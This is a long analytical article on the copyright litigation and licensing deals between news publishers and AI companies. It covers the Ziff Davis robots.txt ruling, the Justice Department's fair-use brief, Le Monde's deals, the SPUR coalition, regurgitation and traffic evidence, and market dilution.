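Ziff Davis did use robots.txt, and says OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, copied its sites anyway. It sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by breaking encryption. Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, even though he had to assume at that stage that Ziff Davis's allegations were true. In *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), he compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler can ignore the file and fetch the page without unlocking anything, so the file doesn't control access. He added that even if it did, ignoring an instruction would not be circumvention.

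The ruling does not make it lawful to copy from a site that has refused. Ziff Davis can still sue for ordinary infringement, and a refusal in robots.txt is good evidence against an implied licence. But fair use needs no consent, so if Stein finds that training and browsing are fair use, a publisher's refusal will have little legal force unless it is backed by a contract or an effective technical barrier. In the same opinion he dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because federal copyright law overrides such state claims. That removes one way to win payment for training without proving copyright infringement.

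Publishers could therefore be treated as agreeing to copying if they leave robots.txt unchanged, while any restrictions they add count only as requests. SPUR's founders wanted common standards for permission and payment, and this dispute shows why they would not leave that work to AI companies. OpenAI decides which agents it runs, what each one is for and when to announce it. A publisher can then allow or block each agent in robots.txt, and do the same for every other AI company's agents, but it cannot use those entries to let a company quote a paragraph for a fee.

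A shared standard might also change how courts interpret a publisher's failure to object. OpenAI appeals to the long-standing custom of search engines copying pages unless somebody objects. If many publishers and a few large AI companies instead adopted a rule that crawlers must ask for terms first, an unblocked page would be weaker evidence of consent. Eighty publishers have a better chance of establishing such a custom than one, though they would still need AI companies to follow it. Stein's opinion also suggests that a technical rule would be stronger if it worked more like a lock than a sign, for example by admitting only crawlers with a valid credential.

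### The Justice Department's statement

Three days before the September motions, the US government sided with OpenAI on training. Federal law lets the Justice Department tell a court about the country's interests in a case, even when the government is not a party. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with national security. It lists military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, improving drones and suggesting targets for missile strikes, and warns that legal rules hindering AI development in the United States would help foreign adversaries that have no such rules.

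How far this supports OpenAI depends on how much licences would slow the company down, and the department is cautious about that. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether paid licensing would be affordable or practical. It says only that licensing would at least hamper innovation and disadvantage American companies against those in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright.

The department's main legal argument relies on the rule that courts judge each use of a work separately. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that people could record television programmes to watch at home, but indicated that selling the recordings might be different. The department applies this rule to AI by treating training and outputs as separate uses. If a chatbot reproduces an article, that answer may infringe copyright, but the department argues that this does not affect whether the training was fair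 use.

The department gives the example of the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed him money each time she later published a book, although her books competed with his. The example is a fair answer to the claim that learning from a text taints everything the learner writes afterwards. It is less convincing as a description of OpenAI, which copied millions of works to build a commercial product.

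Much of the case depends on this separation. A training copy stays on a company's servers and takes no readers from a newspaper. If it does harm one, the harm comes through the finished model's output. A judge who considers training alone will therefore find almost no harm to the market, whatever the product does later. The publishers want the judge to consider the product as a whole. The department's approach is still not enough for OpenAI to win outright, because the statement does not discuss Browse.

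The department also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for licences, and that established media would collect most of the money because they have published so much. It calls the likely result "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It argues that allowing training without licences would help small publishers compete. One of its examples is an independent writer who used a language model to criticise the Times's coverage of how much water data centres consume.

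The first worry is reasonable, because a start-up could not pay dozens of publishers what Amazon reportedly pays the Times. But a licence could charge small developers less, or charge by use. Whether established media would collect most of the money depends on how payments are calculated. Payment per article would favour the Times, which has six million works in this case alone. Payment per use could bring some money to a local site when its report on a council meeting is used to answer a question that no national paper covered, which is one reason SPUR's smaller members might want usage records.

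The News Plaintiffs answered on 28 September. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they told Stein that the statement deserved "no weight at all", partly because the department wrote it before either side had filed its evidence. That is a fair objection to the statement's factual claims, but less so to its reading of the law. They also said the department had not engaged with a May 2025 report on AI training by the US Copyright Office. The department mentions the report in a footnote, calling its reasoning "threadbare" and saying the court owes it no deference. It cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but by the same logic Stein owes the department no deference either.

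The publishers also say the department departed from the White House's AI policy framework of March 2026, which they say encourages licensing. The department quotes the framework's statement that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". The framework does say this, but it also asks Congress to consider licensing systems, including collective ones, while saying that such legislation should not decide when a licence is necessary. The department adds that publishers can sell AI companies access to live or paywalled material even if training is fair use, and that some already do. Under the government's position, a coalition such as SPUR could therefore still write standards for such deals, but AI companies would have less reason to accept them.

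### The Times as a user of OpenAI's models

Both the US government and OpenAI point to the Times's own use of AI. The Department of Justice says in its filing that Times authors use language models to help them "conceptualize and edit" articles. It cites a Futurism article whose headline is about the Times sternly warning freelancers over their use of AI. OpenAI says on its website that the Times used its technology for a Pulitzer-winning story, and accuses the paper of secretly deleting evidence of how extensively it used the models.

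OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier asked the court to make the Times hand over records of its use of AI tools and its statements about them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused. She held that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the copyrighted work, and that the case "is not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI". SDNY Blog, which follows the New York federal court, quotes her comparison with a copyright owner who sues a video game company. In her example, the company could ask about the owner's dealings with the company, but not about which games the owner's employees play.

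Her ruling settled what the Times had to hand over, but Stein could take a different view of the evidence OpenAI obtained anyway. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court let judges weigh the public benefits of copying, so proof that the models are useful may help OpenAI. Evidence from the Times's newsroom adds little to that proof, since OpenAI can already cite more than a billion users.

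## The case for direct deals without a coalition

OpenAI told the court that it needs no licence to train on news, but it already pays some publishers for one. Le Monde, the French daily, signed with OpenAI in March 2024, less than three months after the Times sued, and has since signed with Perplexity and Meta. In June 2026, on the day SPUR announced 30 new members at a congress in Marseille, Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told the congress that his paper would not join an initiative "just to be on the passenger seat and pay fees". He already had partnerships with several platforms and expected to sign more that year, Tobitt reported, and he did not see what SPUR could add. He also thought that acting as a group can make a company "less agile, less powerful", because it dilutes responsibility.

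### What Le Monde gets

*Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026) explains that Le Monde's three contracts cover different uses. OpenAI may train on the paper's articles and use them in ChatGPT's answers. Perplexity may use them in answers but not for training. Meta's AI assistant may draw on them in real time, with links. Langer, who writes a newsletter on AI in the media, says all three contracts guarantee Le Monde a minimum payment. Le Monde shares 25% of the revenue with its staff journalists as a yearly bonus.

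Dreyfus calls the revenue "significant" but has not said how much it is. Even a moderate sum would probably matter to the paper. In 2025 its digital-only subscribers brought in €72 million, while its newsroom of 570 people cost an estimated €81 million. A payment as large as Amazon's reported fee to the Times would more than cover the difference, even after the journalists received their quarter share.

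Dreyfus also says that Le Monde stories in ChatGPT turn readers into paying subscribers 20 times more often than the same stories on Facebook, and 50 times more often than on Google Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. These are conversion rates, so they don't show how many subscribers ChatGPT has brought in. If ChatGPT sent Le Monde a twentieth as many readers as Facebook, both would produce the same number of subscriptions.

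He wants his competitors to sign too. In April he said the lack of French deals worried him, because a market in which only Le Monde could afford to hire journalists would be bad for Le Monde as well. His rivals have since begun to sign without a coalition. OpenAI announced a partnership with the media division of the luxury group LVMH on 16 November 2026 and another with Le Figaro two days later. The Le Figaro deal covers summaries and excerpts of its current and archived articles. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google, had earlier told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. But OpenAI has now signed more than one in France, as well as India's two largest newspaper groups, reportedly for about $5 million and $3 million a year.

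Dreyfus could also cite Denmark, where nearly all news publishers negotiate with technology companies through one organisation and none of them has a deal with OpenAI. The organisation told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on the publishers' work but will not pay, and it sued OpenAI in February 2026. But Danish has few speakers and SPUR does not negotiate for its members, so this is weak evidence against joining SPUR.

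### Buttle's reply

David Buttle, SPUR's project lead, used to work for the Financial Times and was heavily involved in its deal with OpenAI. He debated Dreyfus on stage in Marseille and repeated his answer to Langer in July.

He began by calling Le Monde's OpenAI contract "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side", meaning that OpenAI was paying a publisher that might otherwise sue. This explanation fits the contract's timing and its coverage of training. It also fits OpenAI's agreement with Folha, a Brazilian newspaper that sued the company and then settled by signing with it. It fits Le Monde's contract with Meta less well. Meta signed in December 2025, after a federal judge had ruled in its favour on training in *Kadrey*, and it bought live use of the articles. The law on retrieval is less settled, so Meta may still have been buying some legal safety, but it also needed recent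 news that its models could not have learned in training.

Buttle then overstated his case by arguing that the deal gives Dreyfus only "the illusion of control", since AI companies will use Le Monde's articles whether he signs or not. Le Monde's contract with Perplexity excludes training, and if Perplexity broke that term, Le Monde could sue for breach without having to argue about fair use. But Le Monde would first have to discover the breach, and the evidence is inside Perplexity's systems. Contracting with three companies also doesn't bind the others, and a platform can change the terms it offers to publishers in general. In November 2026 the News Media Association, which represents British publishers, asked the UK government to support the competition regulator in regulating Meta over its new terms for AI scraping, and its chief accused Meta of "holding publishers over a barrel" (Brooker,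 2026, *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*).

Finally, Buttle said that publishers do not have to choose between direct deals and a coalition. The Guardian and the Financial Times both have OpenAI deals, and both helped found SPUR. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, had made the same point in Marseille, describing the founders as "organisations that can get deals". He added that SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing, which he thought would bring publishers less money. SPUR members have continued to make their own deals. Scire (2026) reported in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* that on 30 November Apple named the first publishers it will pay for news in answers from its assistant, Siri AI. At least nine of them belong to SPUR, including the BBC, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the Associated Press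 and The Atlantic.

Dreyfus had asked what SPUR would do for him, though, and being allowed to join doesn't answer that. SPUR could help with his next contract. A guaranteed minimum protects Le Monde if an AI company uses little of its work, but if the company uses a lot, Le Monde needs to know that before it can ask for more. Buttle wants usage to become the market's basic unit of value, as the impression (one showing of an advertisement) is in online advertising. Early deals are now coming up for renewal. Future (2026), a publisher of specialist titles, announced on 3 December that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI.

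Le Monde could also address the complaint about the passenger seat, though expensively, by joining SPUR as a founding member and sitting on its board, as CMA Media, another French group, has done. The French sports daily L'Équipe followed as a member in October, according to Satellifacts' *SPUR* (2026).

### Who signs and who sues

In October, Tobitt counted about 20 publisher deals with OpenAI, which faced a similar number of lawsuits. The two French partnerships in November raised the number of deals slightly. These totals are a poor measure of how many newspapers are on each side, because one lawsuit or contract can cover many titles. More than 30 owners of US local newspapers, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2024, OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced a single agreement that covers The Wall Street Journal,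 the New York Post, The Times of London, The Sun, The Australian and others.

Some publishers, like Le Monde, have relied on licences. Others, including the Danish group, The Seattle Times and Newsday, have gone to court. Several large American companies, like The New York Times, do both. The examples below come from Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) and Scire.

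| Publisher | Has licensed to | Has sued |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity (through Dow Jones and the New York Post), Brave |
| USA Today Co. | Perplexity, Apple | OpenAI |
| CNN | Google, Apple | Perplexity |

News Corp accuses Brave, which makes a web browser, of scraping articles and selling them to AI companies. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI over 19 publications on 8 October 2026, according to *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (Goodman and Sonka, 2026). The Times joined SPUR less than a week later.

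Perplexity and OpenAI each appear in both columns, so publishers evidently don't agree on which AI companies are acceptable partners. Each publisher may simply sell to the companies that offer enough and sue some of those that don't. News Corp had good reason to sell to Meta, which agreed to pay it up to $50 million a year.

### How a lawsuit changes the price of a licence

If Buttle is right about risk, the price of a licence combines what access to the articles is worth to the developer with what the developer would pay to avoid a lawsuit. The figures below are invented.

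Suppose a developer values access to a publisher's articles at $5 million and sees a 40% chance that a court will make it pay that publisher $50 million for past copying. The expected cost of the lawsuit is 40% of $50 million, or $20 million, so the developer would pay up to $25 million for a licence that also ends the claim. If the court upholds fair use before they sign a deal, the developer would pay at most $5 million. If the court rejects fair use, the developer would owe the $50 million for certain and would pay up to $55 million for the same licence.

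The example depends on several assumptions:

- The licence releases the publisher's claim over past copying. Without a release the developer would still face the lawsuit, and would never pay more than $5 million.
- The developer cares only about the average result. It ignores legal fees, and doesn't worry that a large payment will encourage other publishers to ask for one.
- Access is worth the same whoever wins. This probably makes the $55 million too low, because a developer that has lost in court can no longer take the articles for free.
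- The publisher will certainly sue if it gets no deal. If the developer saw only a one in ten chance of that, the expected cost of a lawsuit would fall to $2 million and the ceiling to $7 million.

Suppose there are two such developers, one ruling decides both cases, and the publisher always gets the highest price each developer would pay. The table shows the publisher's total income, before legal costs, under three strategies.

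| Strategy | Fair use upheld | Fair use rejected |
|---|---|---|
| License to both before the ruling | $50 million | $50 million |
| Sue one, license to the other | $30 million | $80 million |
| Sue both | $10 million | $110 million |

With a 40% chance that the court rejects fair use, all three strategies average $50 million but differ in risk. A publisher that sues one developer and licenses to the other gives up some of the possible gain in return for a higher minimum. The two actions are consistent because a licence to one company does not settle the publisher's claims against another.

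The developers offer $25 million each only because they expect a lawsuit otherwise. If they were sure a publisher would never sue, it could get just $5 million from each. Legal costs therefore seem to make licensing to both the best choice only while the developers believe the publisher might sue. Suing one company can strengthen that belief and raise the price another will pay. The Times signed with Amazon 17 months after it sued OpenAI, which is consistent with this, although Amazon may simply have wanted the articles. The public terms of that licence do not show whether the Times released any claims.

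A real ruling would probably move prices less than the example suggests. OpenAI or the publishers could appeal, other judges would not have to follow Stein, and he might accept training but reject retrieval. Buttle expects a ruling against retrieval to have the largest effect. He told Langer it would be "likely to force a licensing market into existence", because a licence would then cost an AI company less than infringement.

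Le Monde's choice is like taking the $25 million in the example. Its guaranteed minimums protect it if OpenAI wins, at least until the contracts end, but it may have given up some of what it could have charged if the publishers win. That is a reasonable trade for a paper whose digital subscriptions do not yet cover its newsroom costs, whereas The Times has the money to take more risk.

### A large publisher's need for SPUR

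The same reasoning suggests that the Times needs a coalition less than most publishers do. It has a large archive and has shown that it can pay for years of litigation, so no AI company can dismiss its threats to sue. CJR observed that the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a lawsuit nor a formal deal. An AI company has little to fear from a local paper in that position, and negotiating a contract could cost more than the paper's articles are worth to the company. Shared terms and a common way of counting use would lower that cost.

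But small publishers cannot enforce such a standard by themselves. Buttle told Langer that an AI company which refuses to report usage is "unlikely to be able to access the most valuable IP on the internet". That will be true only if the owners of the most valuable journalism insist on usage reports. An AI company could leave out a hyperlocal site's articles without most users noticing, but doing without the Times, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse together would be much harder. SPUR therefore probably gains more from the Times's membership than the Times does.

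The Times could still have good reason to join. As a member, it keeps its lawsuits and its freedom to sign deals, so Dreyfus's worry about agility hardly applies. It also has a direct deal with only one buyer, compared with Le Monde's three, and is not among Apple's first publishers. Apple will reportedly pay by use, which means publishers would have to rely on Apple's count. When Scire asked Siri AI for the weekend's top stories, it gave three without linking to any sources, so even a careful reader could not have told whose reporting it had used.

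Direct deals can also make it harder for publishers to agree on shared rules. CJR cites the media writer Kari McMahon's argument that publishers' "knee-jerk" deals with AI companies could hinder industry-wide licensing standards. Once a publisher has a contract that defines use one way, it has less reason to push for a different definition until renewal. This hurts the industry more than it hurts Le Monde, because Dreyfus can collect his guaranteed payments while other publishers develop the standard, then ask for the same usage records in his next contract without having paid any fees.

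## Do AI answers replace news articles?

A newspaper loses readers to AI answers only if the answers replace something they would have read there. The Times says this is happening. OpenAI says it is not, and that even if it were, most of the harm the Times describes would not count under copyright law. The dispute matters for licences as well as the lawsuit, because a publisher needs a higher fee if its readers stay with the chatbot than if they click through to the article.

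Most of the evidence comes from experts paid by one side, and many of the figures are redacted. In October 2026 the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. OpenAI calls it one of the key studies the plaintiffs cited, but does not name it.

### How often ChatGPT repeats articles

In its September brief, OpenAI describes four tests for regurgitation, the word-for-word output of text from training data.

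| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, giving over 68,000 outputs | OpenAI's expert | No reproductions |
| Over 9,400 prompts meant to force out the text of 19 articles, one from each outlet | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Over 250 million prompts meant to force out text, using models and settings that ordinary users cannot reach | Experts for the Times, the regional papers and Ziff Davis | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

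Only the search of real conversations shows what ordinary users received. It gives a reproduction rate of 0.00012%, and the longest passages OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The rate for The Intercept was 0.000002%, or one conversation in 50 million, so at least one expert must have searched more than the 20 million conversations. PPC Land mentions a total of 108 million, in which the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged reproductions. OpenAI's expert thought the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. That helps OpenAI answer the charge that it concealed where text came from, but a reader who knows a passage is from the Times may still not visit the Times.

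The rate is low partly because OpenAI divides by all conversations, including those about computer code or dinner plans. If only 1% of conversations concerned news, the rate among those would be about one in 8,000, which is 100 times higher but still rare. The number of copies also grows with use, and a billion conversations at OpenAI's rate would contain about 1,200.

The publishers dispute the sample. Besides alleging deletions, the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI substituted other conversations for millions of those they had requested, and redacted the text so heavily that it was "unusable". Redaction could greatly affect this count, because a search for identical text may miss a passage if software has removed the names from it. If Stein accepts these allegations, he will learn little from the figure of 24. The publishers' own low counts presumably have the same weakness, since they also depend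 on OpenAI's records.

In the test of 710 articles, OpenAI's expert collected about 96 outputs per article and found no copying. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true share is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 710 articles, that limit is about 0.4%, or roughly 45,000 out of 10.8 million articles. The test rules out frequent copying with prompts of this kind, but it could easily have missed a small group of articles that the models memorized, such as ones that many websites reprinted.

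The two tests with forced prompts instead measure how much text a determined person can get out of a model. They are evidence of what the model stored in training, but not of what readers see. OpenAI's test covered only 19 articles, and its average of 2.3% could mean that every article yielded a few words, or that one yielded 44% and the rest nothing. The publishers' test is much larger. Its result is a share just under 2.6%, but the Times alone has six million articles in the case, so that could mean well over 100,000 articles.

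OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the *Google Books* case, in which the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of a book through Google's snippets and the appeals court still found fair use. The comparison favours OpenAI on the amount of text revealed from any one work. 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words.

### Summaries that copy nothing

A regurgitation rate is a poor measure of how often AI answers replace news articles. If someone asks ChatGPT what a city council decided last night and it answers correctly in its own words, the regurgitation count is zero, yet the user no longer has a reason to open the local paper's report. An exact copy of a 1955 article would add one to the count, but the Times would probably not lose any readers as a result.

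More than 95% of the Times articles in the case are older than OpenAI, which dates its founding to November 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. OpenAI argues that a model that learned facts from old newspapers does not reduce demand for today's news. This argument is persuasive about training but offers little defense of retrieval, because the system can read a report that a newspaper published this morning.

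Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This fits the publishers' account, but people are often wrong about their own habits, and some of those who never click would not have visited a news site anyway. The publishers also listed third-party tools built on ChatGPT, including Bypass Paywall and Article Reader. Article Reader summarises paywalled articles when a user gives it the address. Some people evidently want a substitute for the article, but the tools' existence does not show how many people used them or how well they worked.

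### Visits to the publishers' websites

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to find out whether people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' websites less. He used data on individual users and found no effect for the Times, the regional papers or Ziff Davis. The Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept had too few visitors in the data for this method, so he examined their total traffic instead and again found no effect.

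Following individuals is a better method than watching a newspaper's total traffic, which rises and falls with elections, wars and changes at Google. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT. If someone starts while becoming more interested in the news, that interest could hide a loss of visits. A study can also find no effect because it lacks the statistical power to detect a small one.

According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticised Goldfarb's work but offered no data analysis to show that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. That is a real gap in their case, particularly as the Times has spent more than $20 million on the litigation. The publishers reply that they don't need such an analysis because fair use is a defence, so the companies must prove that they did no harm.

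Kint (2026) takes the same view in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*. He runs Digital Content Next, a trade body to which the Times belongs, and objects that rising traffic across a whole company does not show the effect of a particular use of a particular work. He is right about total traffic. If the Times's traffic grew by 10% but would have grown by 15% without ChatGPT, ChatGPT would still have reduced it. The objection is weaker against Goldfarb, who did not rely on company totals for the largest plaintiffs.

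The same problem affects the figures on subscribers and revenue. According to OpenAI, the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, as it had aimed to, and is growing fast enough to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. Its digital advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $114 million, up 20.7% from a year earlier. Given these figures, ChatGPT probably has not severely damaged the paper so far, but it may have slowed its growth. Ziff Davis's results are more mixed. Its revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025, and its annual report for that year did not list generative AI as a material risk. But in August 2026 it wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. Neither company's accounts separate the effect of AI from other factors.

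The publishers' best evidence may come from Microsoft. Its internal records show that users clicked through to the sites of the Times, the regional papers and Ziff Davis less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, though redactions hide the size of the difference. The evidence is stronger because a defendant made the comparison, using two of its own products. But the two groups of searches may not be alike, since people probably bring different questions to a chatbot and are more likely to use a search engine when looking for a particular article. Microsoft disputes that Copilot produces commercial substitutes for the Times's work, as Axios reported, and has its own experts on economics and consumer behaviour. Lower click-through rates from Copilot are also not evidence about ChatGPT.

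The publishers also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites. By his count, OpenAI fetched 1,500 pages in June 2025 for every visitor it sent back. Google fetched 18, up from two in 2015. These ratios show how little traffic publishers receive for the pages crawlers fetch, but they don't measure how many visits publishers lose to AI answers, because collecting training data also raises the ratio without answering anyone's question.

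### Google's effects and OpenAI's

The largest losses publishers report involve Google, which is not a defendant in the Times's case. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries shown with search results, so they reach people who were already looking at links to publishers. The evidence on these summaries is stronger, because PPC Land reports a randomised study in which they cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. Random assignment makes the people who see the summaries otherwise similar to those who don't, which avoids the main difficulty in Goldfarb's work.

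Publishers' own figures are less reliable but support the same conclusion. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. That figure is the worst case, not the average. The forecast in the title of *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve by Q3 2027* (Reeves, 2026) is based on a study of eight leading British publishers by AOP, a trade body for online publishers. DMG Media and AOP would both gain from tighter regulation of Google.

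The broadest data cover many more sites but are weaker evidence about causes. Chartbeat, an analytics company, found that Google search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. Similarweb, another analytics company, found that US visits to about 100 leading news sites fell by 30%, from roughly 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*). Both comparisons start in the month of a US presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so some decline was likely even without AI.

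Referrals from Google may also have fallen because some people now ask ChatGPT instead of searching there. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, described a research paper that linked wider access to ChatGPT's search feature with a 9% fall in traditional search. A newspaper that lost readers this way would see fewer visits from Google and might blame AI Overviews. Goldfarb's method should in principle catch such losses, since he looked at visits to the publishers' sites. The two findings can both be true if the searches people gave up seldom led to these publishers.

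ChatGPT's behaviour has also changed since the lawsuit began. Its referrals to other websites jumped by 157% overnight on 7 May 2026 and stayed at the new level through the summer, according to *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026). Companies' homepages gained the most. Chatbots still send publishers far less traffic than search engines do, but a study of ChatGPT done before May could already be out of date.

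A ChatGPT answer probably takes fewer clicks from news sites than a Google summary does. Google's summaries appear to people who have already chosen to search the web, while many ChatGPT users ask questions they would never have taken to a newspaper. ChatGPT's answers may well reduce clicks when people ask about the news, but nobody has published a good estimate of the effect per answer.

A publisher needs that estimate to price a licence. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users one answer each, based on a newspaper's reports. Without the chatbot, 200 of them would have visited the paper's site, but only 50 of those 200 click through, so the paper loses 150 visits. If each visit earns 2 cents in advertising, the paper needs at least $3 per 1,000 answers to make up the loss. The AI company can count the answers and the clicks, but not the visits that would have happened without the chatbot. Estimating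 those takes an experiment, such as withholding the answers from a random group of users, and only the AI company could run it on its own product.

### Losses that copyright law may ignore

Even good proof of lost readers might not help the Times in court. In *Google Books*, the appeals court considered a person who finds a fact in a snippet and so doesn't buy the book. It held that such a lost sale generally concerns something copyright doesn't protect, since anyone may repeat a fact. The court also said the effect on the market has to be "meaningful or significant", so some lost sales are not enough.

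OpenAI applies this to both training and browsing. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news because it satisfies people's demand for information, and OpenAI responds that nobody owns information. By that reasoning, proof that the Times had lost a tenth of its readers to ChatGPT would be irrelevant unless ChatGPT had drawn them away by showing the Times's wording.

The publishers rely on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court treated substitution as the central danger in copyright. They can also point out that the appeals court wrote "generally", and that Google showed scattered snippets of a book, while a chatbot can give an organised account of a whole article. A summary may follow the reporter's selection and ordering of the facts closely enough to copy protected expression. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) describes a case in which a federal court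 let news publishers continue a claim against the AI developer Cohere over "substitutive summaries". The court found only that the claim was plausible, and Stein has been less receptive to claims over summaries that share only facts with an article.

Some of these disagreements are about facts: whether OpenAI's sample is sound, whether people who adopted ChatGPT visited the Times less, and how far clicks fell in Copilot. A jury would decide those if the evidence conflicts. Stein can decide now, as a question of law, whether losing a reader because a chatbot supplied a fact counts under copyright law. If he agrees with OpenAI, most of the traffic evidence will no longer matter in court, although it would still matter to a publisher negotiating a price.

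### Market dilution

The publishers have another theory of harm, called market dilution. Under this theory, a company trains a model on human writing, and people use the model to produce huge numbers of competing works, which lowers the value of the originals. The theory does not require any single machine-written work to resemble or replace a particular human one.

The theory entered the AI cases through *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in 2025 because the record was weak. But he wrote in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that AI developers will generally need to pay for training material, because their models can flood the market with competing works. He acknowledged that this kind of indirect harm had never decided a case. The US Copyright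 Office endorsed a similar theory in a May 2025 report.

The news publishers apply the theory to what they call pink slime, low-quality text that imitates local journalism and is often plagiarised or remixed from real reporting. They say that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. That fits a price of roughly $10 per million tokens, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word and the articles would total some 670 million tokens. Each article would cost less than a cent, while the Times spends about $4,000 on each work it produces, by Sulzberger's figures. As an example of a pink slime business, the publishers cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

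The low price shows that a flood is affordable, but not that it has taken readers or advertising from the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how such sites use its models, alleging that the sites divert traffic and revenue from reputable publishers.

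The U.S. Department of Justice asked Stein to reject the whole theory, calling Chhabria's application of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It relies partly on its argument that a court should judge training separately from outputs. It also argues that copyright protects an author's expression and not a genre, so a machine-written article that resembles no particular Times article competes with the Times only as another newspaper does. The department adds that Chhabria's discussion did not decide the case, and that the two sides had barely argued the point before him. It further argues that the public benefits of language models far outweigh any such loss, and that if new technology calls for a new kind of protection, Congress should create it.

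OpenAI (2026) likewise argued in the book authors' cases that the law does not recognise dilution as a harm. Rijo noted that several outside briefs also attack the theory. The law professor Matthew Sag finds the department's rebuttal persuasive, and stresses that Chhabria ruled for Meta in the end. OpenAI quoted Sag's brief among those supporting it, so he is not a neutral observer of the case.

The point about genre is strong, because a rule against competition in general would let established newspapers charge any newcomer who had learned from them. But the department applies a test for copying to a question about market harm. Courts compare works for similarity to decide whether somebody copied protected expression, and OpenAI copied whole articles for training. The fourth factor concerns the effect of that copying on the market, and the statute's text does not require the effect to come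 through a similar work. Chhabria thought the usual focus on similarity made little sense for a technology that can turn millions of copied works into an unlimited supply of new ones. No appeals court has yet chosen between these readings in a case about language models.

If Stein accepted the dilution argument, he would still have to connect the flood of AI-written articles with the copying of these publishers' work. A model trained on everything except the Times could probably write a passable local news story, so leaving out one archive would hardly reduce the supply of pink slime. The Supreme Court has partly dealt with this problem by asking what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and a model trained on no publisher's news would probably produce worse imitations. The department accepts that this question can be relevant, but says the competition must still arise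 from the particular use and from sufficiently similar works.

Some plaintiffs are more exposed to this kind of harm than others. Pink slime sites pose as local newsrooms and can compete with regional papers for readers and advertising. The Times depends heavily on subscribers who chose it specifically, and few of them are likely to leave for a fake local paper.

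## Does the law protect a market in AI licences?

A publisher that cannot show it lost readers to ChatGPT can still argue that it was harmed by losing a licence fee. Amazon reportedly pays the Times at least $20 million a year for rights that include training, while OpenAI trained on the paper's articles without a licence. If Judge Stein does not count the missing fee as harm under the fourth fair use factor, the Amazon agreement shows only that one company chose to pay. If he does, the agreement becomes evidence against OpenAI, and SPUR's standards might also help the Times because they could make such licences easier to write.

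### The circularity objection

An AI company owes a licence fee only if it needed permission, and courts use the fair use test to decide whether it did. Suppose a critic quotes a paragraph from a novel in a hostile review, and the novelist says she would have charged $50 for it. If a court counted that $50 as harm, the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm, would weigh against every critic who quotes anything. Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, wrote in a 1990 article that every fair use costs the owner some royalty, because by definition the user has not paid one. The Supreme Court warned of the same problem in *Google v. Oracle*.

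It is just as circular for a judge to ignore the fee because the copier needed no licence, since that also assumes the answer. Leval evidently did not think his point meant courts should ignore every lost fee, because two years later he ruled against the oil company Texaco in a dispute over photocopying. Publishers now rely most on the appeal decision in that case.

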